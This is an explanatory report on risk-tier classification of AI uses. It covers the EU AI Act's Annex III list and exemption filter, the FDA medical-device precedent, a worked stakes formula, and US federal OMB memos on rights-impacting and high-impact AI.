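# How institutions sort AI uses by risk, and where their lists go wrong

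## What a risk tier is and what it decides

A risk tier is a level that an institution assigns to a particular use of artificial intelligence to decide which safeguards the use must have. Legislatures, government agencies, courts and companies all keep lists that sort uses this way. The best known is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that bans a few uses, places heavy duties on a longer list of high-risk uses and leaves most others alone. US federal agencies apply a category called "high-impact", and Canada's government calculates a score from a questionnaire. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same approach in a Council of Europe treaty, a Brazilian bill and the work of the international standards bodies, though these differ on what it requires.

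Most of these lists classify use cases. A use case is a job someone gives an AI system in a particular setting, such as ranking applicants for nursing posts.

### Why institutions classify the use, and what follows

One language model can draft a birthday message, summarise a medical record and rank asylum claims. A single tier for the model would be too strict for the birthday message or too lax for the asylum claim. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, adds that rules about applications give the same treatment to technologies that have the same effects, and that legislators don't have to rewrite such rules whenever the technology changes. The company that trains a general-purpose model also cannot foresee most of the settings in which customers will use it.

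Some rules do apply to models themselves. The EU Act adds duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which it presumes carry "systemic risk". Ebers objects that smaller models can be just as dangerous, and reports that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold that would spare their own start-ups. Still, model rules try to fill a real gap. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), an Australian government report that favoured sorting by use conceded that the method could miss unpredictable risks from the most advanced models.

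A risk tier decides which rules apply to an AI use, from a ban to no requirements. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe the Act's tiers as three ways of handling a risk: avoid it, reduce it or accept it. The Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Providers of high-risk systems must test and document them, design them for human oversight and, before sale, put them through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. People affected by a high-risk system can in some cases demand an explanation of the decision. Chatbots and some other systems are subject to disclosure rules, and for everything else the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Other lists require a human in the loop (a person who must check or approve an output before it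 takes effect), an entry in a public register or a right of appeal.

A system just below the boundary between two tiers may face almost none of the requirements that apply just above it, so it matters a great deal how the institution draws that boundary.

### Five ways to draw the line

- **By field.** Any system that helps decide who gets hired, or whom the police investigate, goes in the upper tier.
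- **By task.** Drafting and transcribing go in the lower tier, wherever they happen.
- **By influence on a decision.** Software that settles a benefit claim rates higher than software that gives background to the official who settles it.
- **By the tool approved.** Court staff may use the assistant that the court has licensed, and may not use a public chatbot.
- **By a score.** Officials answer a set of questions about the system, and the total number of points fixes the level.

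Most real lists mix these. The EU's high-risk list starts from fields such as employment, law enforcement and the courts, names use cases within each, and lets a provider exclude a system that does only certain limited tasks.

Medical software has one of the clearest boundaries based on influence. The FDA (Food and Drug Administration), which regulates medicines and devices in the US, publishes a table that grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software treats or diagnoses it, "drives" the clinician's management of the case, or only informs it. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is at level IV, the highest. Software that only informs decisions about the same condition is at level II, as is software that diagnoses a non-serious one. The table comes from a framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2014), so regulators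 were grading software by influence years before the AI Act.

Each kind of boundary has its own weakness. A field is easy to recognise, but it includes trivial tools as well as dangerous ones. A task label, the short name under which a use is classified, doesn't describe the setting. Influence is closer to what matters, but it depends on how much busy people rely on an output, which the developer may never observe. Approval of a tool can protect confidential data without controlling what staff do with the tool. A score can combine many factors, but it depends on someone choosing sensible weights.

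All five also treat a system as fixed, with a definite boundary. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how a model rated low-risk on its own can produce high-risk outcomes once an organisation builds it into a longer chain of decisions, and how a firm can split or rebrand a high-risk system to get it under a threshold.

### Who decides the tier

The organization that builds or uses an AI system usually assigns its risk tier, which is called self-classification. EU legislators wrote the high-risk list, but the company that sells a system decides whether its product matches an entry and whether the exemption applies. A US agency classifies its own uses, and a company's review board classifies the company's projects.

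There are practical reasons for this. The developer or user knows what the system is for and holds the logs needed to estimate its error rate. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) notes in a survey of the legal arguments that regulators also tend to have less technical expertise than the firms they oversee. Some scholars have proposed a licensing agency instead, an "FDA for Algorithms", but it would need the staff to examine systems before release.

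The body that chooses the tier also pays the costs of a high one, so it has a reason to choose a low one. Gasiola and colleagues call the result "risk hacking". A firm can pick whichever interpretation of "probability" suits it. Under one common interpretation, a harm that nobody has recorded has a probability of zero, so firms benefit from not looking for harms.

People who classify honestly also make mistakes, even with a purpose-built tool and systems they know. In *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), 78 employees of one very large company used an online questionnaire that walked them through the EU tiers with definitions and examples. The researchers watched 11 of them classify real projects from their own work. Several misclassified their system because they answered the questions about prohibited practices by thinking about how somebody might misuse it, when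 the questions concerned its intended use. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 had trouble working out whether any of some twenty other EU product laws already required an outside assessment of their system. The study measured difficulty and confidence more than accuracy, so it does not show how often people choose the wrong tier.

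### What a tier should track

A tier is right or wrong only by comparison with something. Here that something is the stakes, meaning the harm a use can do:

**stakes = people affected × error rate × share of errors uncaught × severity**

The first three terms give the number of people harmed, and severity is how badly each person is harmed. A human reviewer may reduce the third term by catching errors before they hurt anyone, but does not change the error rate.

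Suppose a court system uses speech recognition to transcribe 50,000 hearings, with one person's interests at stake in each, and an employer uses AI to rank 200 job applicants. Suppose also that a harmful error is equally severe in both cases.

| Invented use | People affected | Consequential errors | Uncaught | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | 50,000 | 1% (500) | 20% | 100 |
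| Ranking applicants | 200 | 10% (20) | 50% | 10 |

A list that sorts uses by task would rate the transcription low-risk and the ranking high-risk, even though the transcription harms ten times as many people. The ranking would do as much total harm only if each wrong ranking were ten times as bad as each wrong transcript.

The same figures support the opposite order. Any one applicant has a 5% chance of harm, and any one person at a hearing has a 0.2% chance, so the applicant's risk is 25 times as high. Gasiola and colleagues trace much of the confusion about risk to this choice of what to count. The chance that a single interaction does harm may be tiny while the chance that at least one does harm during the year is close to certain. Their example is social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health very slightly but the total effect may be large. A regulator who cares about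 total harm will worry about the transcripts, while one who thinks no individual should face a 5% chance of unfair treatment will worry about the ranking. The figures alone can't show which regulator is right.

Multiplying severity by probability can also put a catastrophic but very unlikely harm in a low tier, because the product is small. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU Act avoids this because it puts severity first and probability second. Its ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, for instance, has exceptions but does not depend on how often the technology makes errors.

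Severity is also the hardest term to estimate. An EU court once ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad, but nobody has a comparable figure for an unfair trial. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness without pricing them. With harms ranked this way, the formula is most reliable for comparing uses whose errors hurt people about equally.

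Few lists include any of these numbers. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system meets it.

### How a list goes wrong

A list can misjudge the stakes of a use in several ways. It may rate the use too low, as a task-based list would do with the transcription above. It may also rate the use too high. Ebers gives the examples of tools that find duplicate records or polish the wording of a text, which can fall under the EU's high-risk list merely because of the sector in which people use them. An exemption may release a system that should carry the duties. Or the use may be missing from every list. Ebers mentions robots that keep elderly people in care company with daily conversation. These robots do not count as medical devices and so can escape the high-risk tier, though they may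 affect a person's mental health.

The remaining failure occurs when an institution puts a use in the right tier but doesn't carry out the safeguards. People can then be harmed even though the rating was correct.

Rating a use too high deserves as much attention as rating it too low, because the harms are easy to overlook. If the invented court gave up transcription to escape the paperwork, some people would have no record of their hearing, and they would not appear in any incident report. Ebers argues that the EU Act weighs harms but not benefits. European medical device law weighs both, so a maker may sell an opaque diagnostic system if it can show that the gain in accuracy outweighs the risk. He also complains that the provider of a harmless tool in a listed sector must prove and document the exemption. His paper had support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, but the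 point does not depend on trusting the industry. The Australian report made a similar case for leaving parcel-sorting software alone. Reviewers also have limited time, and checking a duplicate finder leaves them less of it for the asylum claims.

### The medical device precedent and the critics

Regulators sorted products into tiers long before AI. In 1962 the Kennedy administration proposed treating medical devices much as the law treated new drugs, but the plan failed. In 1970 a government committee under Ted Cooper, a senior federal health official, proposed three classes based on how much regulation each device needed: general controls for the simplest devices, standards for the middle class and individual review for the rest (Institute of Medicine, *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, 2010). Congress adopted the scheme in 1976, after alarm over the Dalkon Shield,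 an intrauterine contraceptive device.

That law told the FDA to assign device types to classes and let it move a type when new information justified the change, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains. Most AI lists have no similar provision for moving a use between tiers. Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, credits the scheme with helping to bring tens of thousands of devices to market while protecting patients. She runs the FDA's device centre and was writing for the law's fiftieth anniversary.

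A device can be in the right risk class without getting the review meant for that class. Devices in the FDA's top class were supposed to undergo premarket approval, its strictest review, but a transitional arrangement let many through a lighter route, on which a maker shows only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Medical Devices* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that 20 high-risk device types could still use the lighter route in October 2008, 32 years after the 1976 law. The FDA had correctly placed all-metal hip replacements in the top class, but its requirement that they get full approval took effect only in May 2016, according to its *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* page.

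Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sets out the general case for and against risk regulation. She notes in its favour that a person harmed by an opaque system may never be able to prove in court what caused the harm, and that some harms are too small and scattered for anyone to sue over. Rules that apply before release can change a system's design and prevent the damage. She also argues that risk regulation usually assumes the technology will be used and needs only fixing. It deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, such as a loss of dignity, and it lets experts present political choices as technical ones. It also tends to leave injured people without compensation, and where lawsuits disappear, regulators lose one way of learning that a rating was wrong.

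The strongest objection to the stakes formula concerns rights. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the EU's move from a rights-based to a risk-based approach weakens its protection of human rights. Ebers, who defends risk-based regulation, concedes much of this. He accepts that regulators cannot trade a violation of a fundamental right against efficiency, and that totals for a whole society can hide an immense harm to one person. He would add other kinds of rules alongside the tiers and revise the tiers as evidence comes in. Kaminski also accepts that AI needs some risk regulation, but she faults lawmakers for repeatedly choosing the same few tools and leaving out others, such as compensation.

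## The EU AI Act: the Annex III list and its exemption

Under the EU AI Act, the provider makes the first judgement about a system's tier, and must do so before the system goes on sale or into service. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or commissions it, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. It first checks that the software counts as an AI system, then compares the system's intended purpose with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the purpose matches an entry, the provider can see whether the exemption in Article 6(3), known as the filter, applies. It must also check whether the system profiles people, because a listed system that does so can never use the filter.

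The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive body, published it for comment on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to Arendt, a Luxembourg law firm. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

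### Software that counts, and the product route

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some automated decision-making falls outside that definition. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up a family's income and compares the total with a threshold typed in by an official infers nothing. The Act therefore gives it no risk tier, even if a mistyped threshold would deprive many families of a benefit.

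Software that counts as AI under the Act can be classed as high-risk by two routes. The first, Article 6(1), covers AI that is a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Annex III exemption does not apply to this route.

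The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route in July 2026. Software that only assists users, saves time or improves performance now does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's regulation on machines.

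The second route, Article 6(2), runs through Annex III and depends on the system's intended purpose.

### What the provider says the system is for

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents, including the context and conditions of that use. It excludes misuse, even misuse that the provider could foresee. Several of the employees whom Schnitzer and colleagues watched classifying their own projects had trouble with this distinction.

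Because the intended purpose depends on the provider's own words, loose marketing can put a product in a higher tier. The European Commission applies this to general-purpose tools such as chat assistants. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the tool could feasibly do the job. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising or the examples promote it. On this reading, a company that sells an assistant "for every task in your office" and shows it ranking job applicants in a demonstration video has sold a high-risk system, even if the contract forbids that use.

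Read literally, this would put many chat assistants in the high-risk tier, since their makers advertise them for almost anything. Makers will probably respond by writing exclusions into every document they publish. Responsibility then moves to the customer, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, if a town council buys a general assistant whose maker has ruled out benefits decisions and sets it up to assess benefits claims, the council becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

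The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help the new one with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that has done so need not tell the council about its assistant's weaknesses, even though the council needs that information more than a customer who followed the instructions.

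### The eight areas

Annex III names eight areas, and within each area a small number of uses.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning; judging the right level of education; monitoring students for prohibited behaviour |
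| Employment | Recruiting people; managing them at work |
| Essential services and benefits | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scores; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | A person's risk of becoming a victim; lie detectors; the reliability of evidence; the risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors; risks that travellers pose; asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
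| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections or referendums |

The list is exhaustive, so a system used in one of these areas is not high-risk under Annex III unless its particular use is listed. According to the European Commission, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport chip falls outside the biometrics entry, because it confirms an identity the traveller has claimed, unless it also compares the face with a police database. The Commission also says the law enforcement entries do not cover an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, because the firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police.

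Whether the list covers a credit-scoring system depends partly on who is being scored. It includes systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that score companies from their balance sheets. The Commission also excludes checks on an owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the borrower. The type of loan matters too. Assessing someone for a mortgage is high-risk, but assessing the same person for a holiday loan is not, because the Commission doesn't regard a holiday loan as an essential service.

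The name of a task is a poor guide to its risk tier, as fraud detection shows. The credit entry in Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's tool for spotting forged income statements is not high-risk, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. A benefits authority's tool that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk, even though a human takes over after the flag. The Commission reasons, sensibly, that a flag can delay or suspend a claim or lead to its rejection, but a false flag can delay a mortgage too. The tiers differ because of how legislators worded the entries, and the stakes formula would put the two tools much closer together.

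Even a high-risk rating says nothing about whether a use is lawful. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still forbid it.

### Human reviewers and linked systems

A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding human review. The European Commission reasons, in paragraph 70 of the draft, that a person checking the output does not change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so oversight can't itself be grounds for exemption. Human involvement counts only indirectly, as evidence that the software's own task is small enough to qualify for the exemption.

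Under paragraph 75, the Commission treats several parts as one system, with a single risk tier, if together they materially influence decisions about individuals. A part that would qualify for the exemption on its own then loses it. The Commission also applies this to AI agents that act in a chain, if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The rule is meant to stop providers from designing systems to avoid the list, and it partly addresses the complaint about split systems in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*.

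A part of an AI system keeps its exemption if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that influence the individual case. This rule is easiest to apply when one company builds the whole system, and harder when an office buys a document reader from one supplier and a scoring tool from another and connects them itself. The suppliers may not know about each other, and each has already classified its own product. The office would then probably have to take on the provider's duties, but it might go unnoticed that the office has built a new system.

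### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no filter, so every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament then made several changes to the text. Both thought the automatic rule too broad but proposed different ways to soften it.

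The Council's position of December 2022 would have exempted a listed system whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. The Parliament's position of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the national regulator, which would then have had three months to object.

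The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the final Act was published in July 2024. It keeps the Parliament's phrase about significant risk and the Council's idea that a system with a minor part in a decision should be treated more lightly. But it replaces the open-ended judgement with four conditions and adds the bar on profiling. It also drops the three-month review. Instead, the provider documents its own assessment and registers the system in a public database, and a regulator can look into it later.

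### The four conditions, and where each stops

A listed system qualifies for the filter if it meets any one of the four conditions. Under paragraph 88 of the draft, the provider does not separately assess whether the system is risky. The European Commission accepts that some risk may remain after a system meets a condition. To compensate, it asks for a narrow reading of the filter, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets all four conditions in light of the principle that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

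Point (a) covers narrow procedural tasks, such as changing the format of data or putting documents into fixed categories. A school system may use AI to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for, because that information is already on the form. Software that makes a value judgement does not meet the condition. In the Commission's visa example, the software can scan each file, sort the contents into folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It no longer qualifies if it labels material "useful" or "less useful", hides documents, suggests next steps or assesses whether the applicant is credible. Software that produces scores or rankings usually fails the condition too.

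Point (b) covers systems that improve the result of work a person has already completed. Such a system typically polishes the wording of a decision after the official has made it, or links each conclusion to the evidence for it. The Commission points out that legislators chose the word "improve" and not "review", so software that checks a finished plan and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify. Neither does any "improvement" that changes someone's rights or financial position.

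Point (c) lets software look for patterns in past decisions, or for decisions that depart from the pattern. The Act's example is a tool that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. The software's findings may lead a person to reopen a decision, which gives it more influence than the other conditions allow, so the limits are tighter. The human assessment has to be complete, and the software can only compare and may not propose a new result. A person has to review any discrepancy properly, using the original evidence and an explanation of why the software flagged it.

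The last condition, point (d), covers preparation for an assessment, including indexing, searching and linking files. A system may show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, because these are the same whoever the claimant is. Once it evaluates the particular claim or recommends an outcome, its work is no longer preparatory. A preparatory task must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during one. Some tasks meet both conditions.

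These limits are clear at the extremes and less so in between. Searching is on the list of preparatory tasks, yet almost any search tool ranks its results, and ranking usually takes software out of the procedural condition. Summaries are even harder to classify. The Commission says that software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits can use the filter. But writing a summary means deciding what matters and leaving out the rest, which is close to marking some passages "useful" and dropping the others. The Commission says the official must also review the relevant information in the reports themselves, so this exemption does rest on a human check.

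Its two chatbot examples are more convincing. The filter can apply if an official asks a chatbot how old an applicant is. But if the official asks how the law applies to that applicant, the system is high-risk because the answer influences the decision.

### Profiling

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. A listed system that does this is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling shoppers for advertising does not make software high-risk, because advertising is not on the list.

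Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve any judgement about them. Customs software also does not profile anyone when it uses shipping and payment details to estimate whether a container of goods breaks the rules.

The profiling bar can catch tools that profile people who are not the subject of the decision. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Pattern detection might have qualified under point (c), but the tool is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's example of the teacher, since a tool that finds that one named teacher marks too harshly comes close to evaluating that teacher's performance at work. In the Commission's more careful parallel example, a benefits office's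 tool studies past decisions for quality control and does not evaluate the staff.

### One benefits office, three versions of the software

Suppose a benefits office uses software to help with sickness benefit claims. The software's supplier keeps adding features, and an official always makes the final decision.

| Version | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files each document under "identity", "income" or "medical", and marks exact duplicates | On the list, but the filter applies |
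| 2 | Also labels each document "relevant" or "less relevant" to the claim | High-risk |
| 3 | Also recommends granting or refusing the claim | High-risk |

Version 1 is an AI system because it infers the right folder from each document's content. Its purpose is to help evaluate eligibility for a public benefit, which is listed in Annex III. Similarly, the European Commission treats translating benefit applications as a task that falls within the entry but is exempt under the filter. Filing closely resembles the visa example, so it should qualify as a narrow procedural task, provided that the software does not profile the claimants. The supplier must still document its reasoning and register the system.

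The tier changes at version 2. A relevance label is a value judgement about the evidence, and an official with a full caseload will naturally read the "relevant" pile first and may never open the other one. If the supplier argued that the labels are a form of search, and so a preparatory task, the argument would probably fail. The Commission says that a task's role in the process and its closeness to the final decision matter, and these labels concern one claimant's evidence and shape what the official sees when deciding.

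Version 3 has much more influence than version 2 but is in the same tier. A system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is plainly high-risk, and it is one of the Commission's examples. The filing feature from version 1 also loses its exemption if it feeds the recommendation, because the parts now count as one system.

Requiring an official to approve each recommendation would not change the system's tier. Neither would selling the labelling feature as a separate product, if customers are meant to use it with the rest of the system.

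In a hypothetical example, version 1 handles 60,000 claims a year and misfiles an important document in 0.5% of them, or 300 claims. If officials miss a fifth of those mistakes, 60 people get a decision made without their evidence. A small trial of version 3 covers 500 claims and gives bad advice in 4% of them, or 20 claims. If officials catch half of those errors, 10 people receive a wrong decision. Version 1, the exempt system, harms six times as many people, although each claimant in the trial runs twenty times the risk. The filter depends on the kind of task the software performs, and none of its four conditions requires the supplier to count claims or measure errors.

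### Who checks the provider

A provider that claims the exemption avoids nearly all the duties of the high-risk tier, so the exemption is an obvious opening for the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe. The Act has several safeguards against this, some stronger than others.

The narrow reading of the conditions helps, and so does the requirement to document the reasoning. The European Commission expects the provider to describe the system's purpose, the Annex III entry it matches, the condition that applies and why, and the reason the system does not profile anyone. Regulators can ask for this file at any time. Under Article 80, a regulator can re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them. Lewis Silkin (2026), a British law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaking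 the Act's high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

All of this depends on a regulator choosing to look, and the register is where a regulator, journalist or customer would find out that an exemption exists. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems. Parliament and Council kept the duty when they passed the amending law in July 2026, explaining in the preamble that registration remains crucial for supervision and public accountability.

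They did shorten the form, removing the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on the market. An entry will still include the condition that the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. This hardly matters for version 1 of the benefits software, since the condition is obvious from the description. For a borderline case like the relevance labels, an outsider would most want to read the missing summary, and now only a regulator can ask for it.

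The shorter form does go part of the way to meet Ebers's complaint about paperwork for harmless tools.

Another problem is that the provider classifies the system before anyone uses it, based on what it is supposed to do. The exemption for summaries of medical reports is based on the assumption that officials will also check the reports. Whether they do depends on the office, its staffing and how good the summaries seem, none of which the provider knows at release. If officials stop opening the reports after a few months, they are basing decisions on the summaries, while the provider's file still describes a supporting tool.

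The Act makes this worse by freeing exempted systems from the provider and deployer duties in its chapter on high-risk systems, including the duty to organise human oversight. The exemption can therefore depend on a human check that nobody has a duty under that chapter to maintain. Regulators could still step in if they learned that the check was not being done. A simple fix would be to exempt a system only if its provider collects evidence after release that officials do the review, but the draft guidelines do not require this.

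The lack of a test of actual risk is easier to defend. Under the Parliament's 2023 wording, a provider would have had to decide whether a risk was "significant", which could lead to long arguments and, as Gasiola and colleagues showed with "probability", let the provider choose a convenient answer. Whether software ranks documents is much easier to decide, and a regulator can check by looking at the product. The drawback is that the filter can exempt a system that makes many errors and keep one that makes hardly any classed as high-risk.

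### The postponement

None of the duties for Annex III systems apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both postponements cover the classification rules and the requirements that follow from them.

The legislators' two main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late too. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research, the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

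Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to complete one before they start using a system and send the results to the regulator.

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union, this concession attaches to the type and model of system, so a provider that sells its first copy in November 2027 can go on selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design has changed. The benefits office would have to bring version 3 into line by then, while a private employer could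 keep an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely.

For software that its maker updates every few weeks, a great deal will depend on what counts as a significant change.

### How the list can change

The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, a type of legislation that Parliament and the Council authorise it to make. Article 7 lets it add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also add conditions to the filter or change existing ones. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object before a delegated act takes effect.

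Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year, which makes the Act more like the American system for medical devices than most AI lists are. However, the Act does not require the Commission to find out how often exempted systems go wrong, the information that would make a review most useful. The register records that exempted systems exist, but incident reporting applies to high-risk systems.

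The limit to eight areas is the larger constraint. The companion robots that Ebers mentions fall outside all eight, so the Commission could not list them however strong the evidence of harm became. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act itself, which they have shown they can do fairly quickly when they agree. The 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the Annex III rules are due to start.

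## US federal agencies: from rights-impacting to high-impact

In the US federal government, the agency that uses an AI system makes the first judgement about its risk tier, whereas under the EU Act the company that supplies the system does. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, sets the rules. It issues them as memos, which bind agencies but not private companies and carry no fines. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on its draft rules, reports that some commenters wanted agencies' budgets to depend on compliance. OMB would not commit to that.

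OMB's memo M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under President Biden, had two categories of AI that needed extra safeguards. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 under President Trump and has one category. Neither memo covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards.

### Two categories in 2024

OMB's Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. That decision or action had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services such as healthcare. Safety-impacting AI was AI whose output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect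 human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A system could be in both categories.

An appendix listed 14 purposes that OMB presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting. The safety list included controlling dams and moving robots around a workplace. The rights list included screening tenants, predicting reoffending and deciding who gets a federal benefit. Both lists included medical diagnosis and treatment.

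The lists used a broader test than the definitions. OMB presumed that a use on either list belonged in its category if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. A tool that significantly influenced asylum decisions without being a principal basis for them was therefore presumed rights-impacting, even though it did not meet the definition. The agency could decide that the tool did not belong in the category, but it had to give its reasons in writing.

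OMB added the word "principal" in response to the public consultation. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), OMB's draft of the memo, covered any output that served as "a basis" for a decision. OMB received 208 submissions, and some commenters complained that the definitions would sweep in innocuous uses. Others wanted a complete list of risky uses, or tiers like those in the EU Act. OMB refused both because it thought that no list could cover everything the government does and that risk depends heavily on context. Elsewhere in its reply, it gave the example of a text summariser, which needs very different testing depending on whether it summarises news articles or reviews applications for veterans' benefits.

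### The safeguards and waivers of 2024

From 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply nine safeguards to any use in either category or stop using the AI. Among other things, they had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. They then had to monitor it, train its operators and describe it publicly in plain language. If the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. Ebers faults the EU Act for leaving out this comparison.

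Rights-impacting uses needed six more safeguards. Agencies had to check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, consult the people affected and keep monitoring for discrimination. They had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as the loss of a benefit. Where practicable, they also had to have a human reconsider such decisions on request and let people opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead. The opt-out did not apply to AI used only to investigate fraud or crime.

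An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. The agency's own chief AI officer, a senior official every agency had to appoint, could also waive one or more safeguards for a particular system. The officer first had to conclude, based on a written risk assessment, that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

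### One category in 2025

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) rescinded the earlier memo on 3 April 2025 to speed up AI adoption. In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow progress with AI.

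The new memo merges the two categories into high-impact AI. A use belongs in this category if a decision or action rests on the AI's output as a principal basis and has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

1. a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. their access to programmes such as housing, education, jobs, credit and insurance
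3. their ability to get essential government services
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety and the infrastructure the country depends on
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

The environment, which M-24-10 protected in its own right, is missing. So is the earlier memo's explicit mention of voting infrastructure.

The Brookings think tank's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the change as a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is "the principal basis" for them. That is true of the lists of presumed uses but not of the definitions, which already used the principal-basis test in 2024. Both memos also say "a" principal basis. A decision can have more than one, so an official who asks whether the AI was *the* principal basis applies a narrower test than OMB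 wrote.

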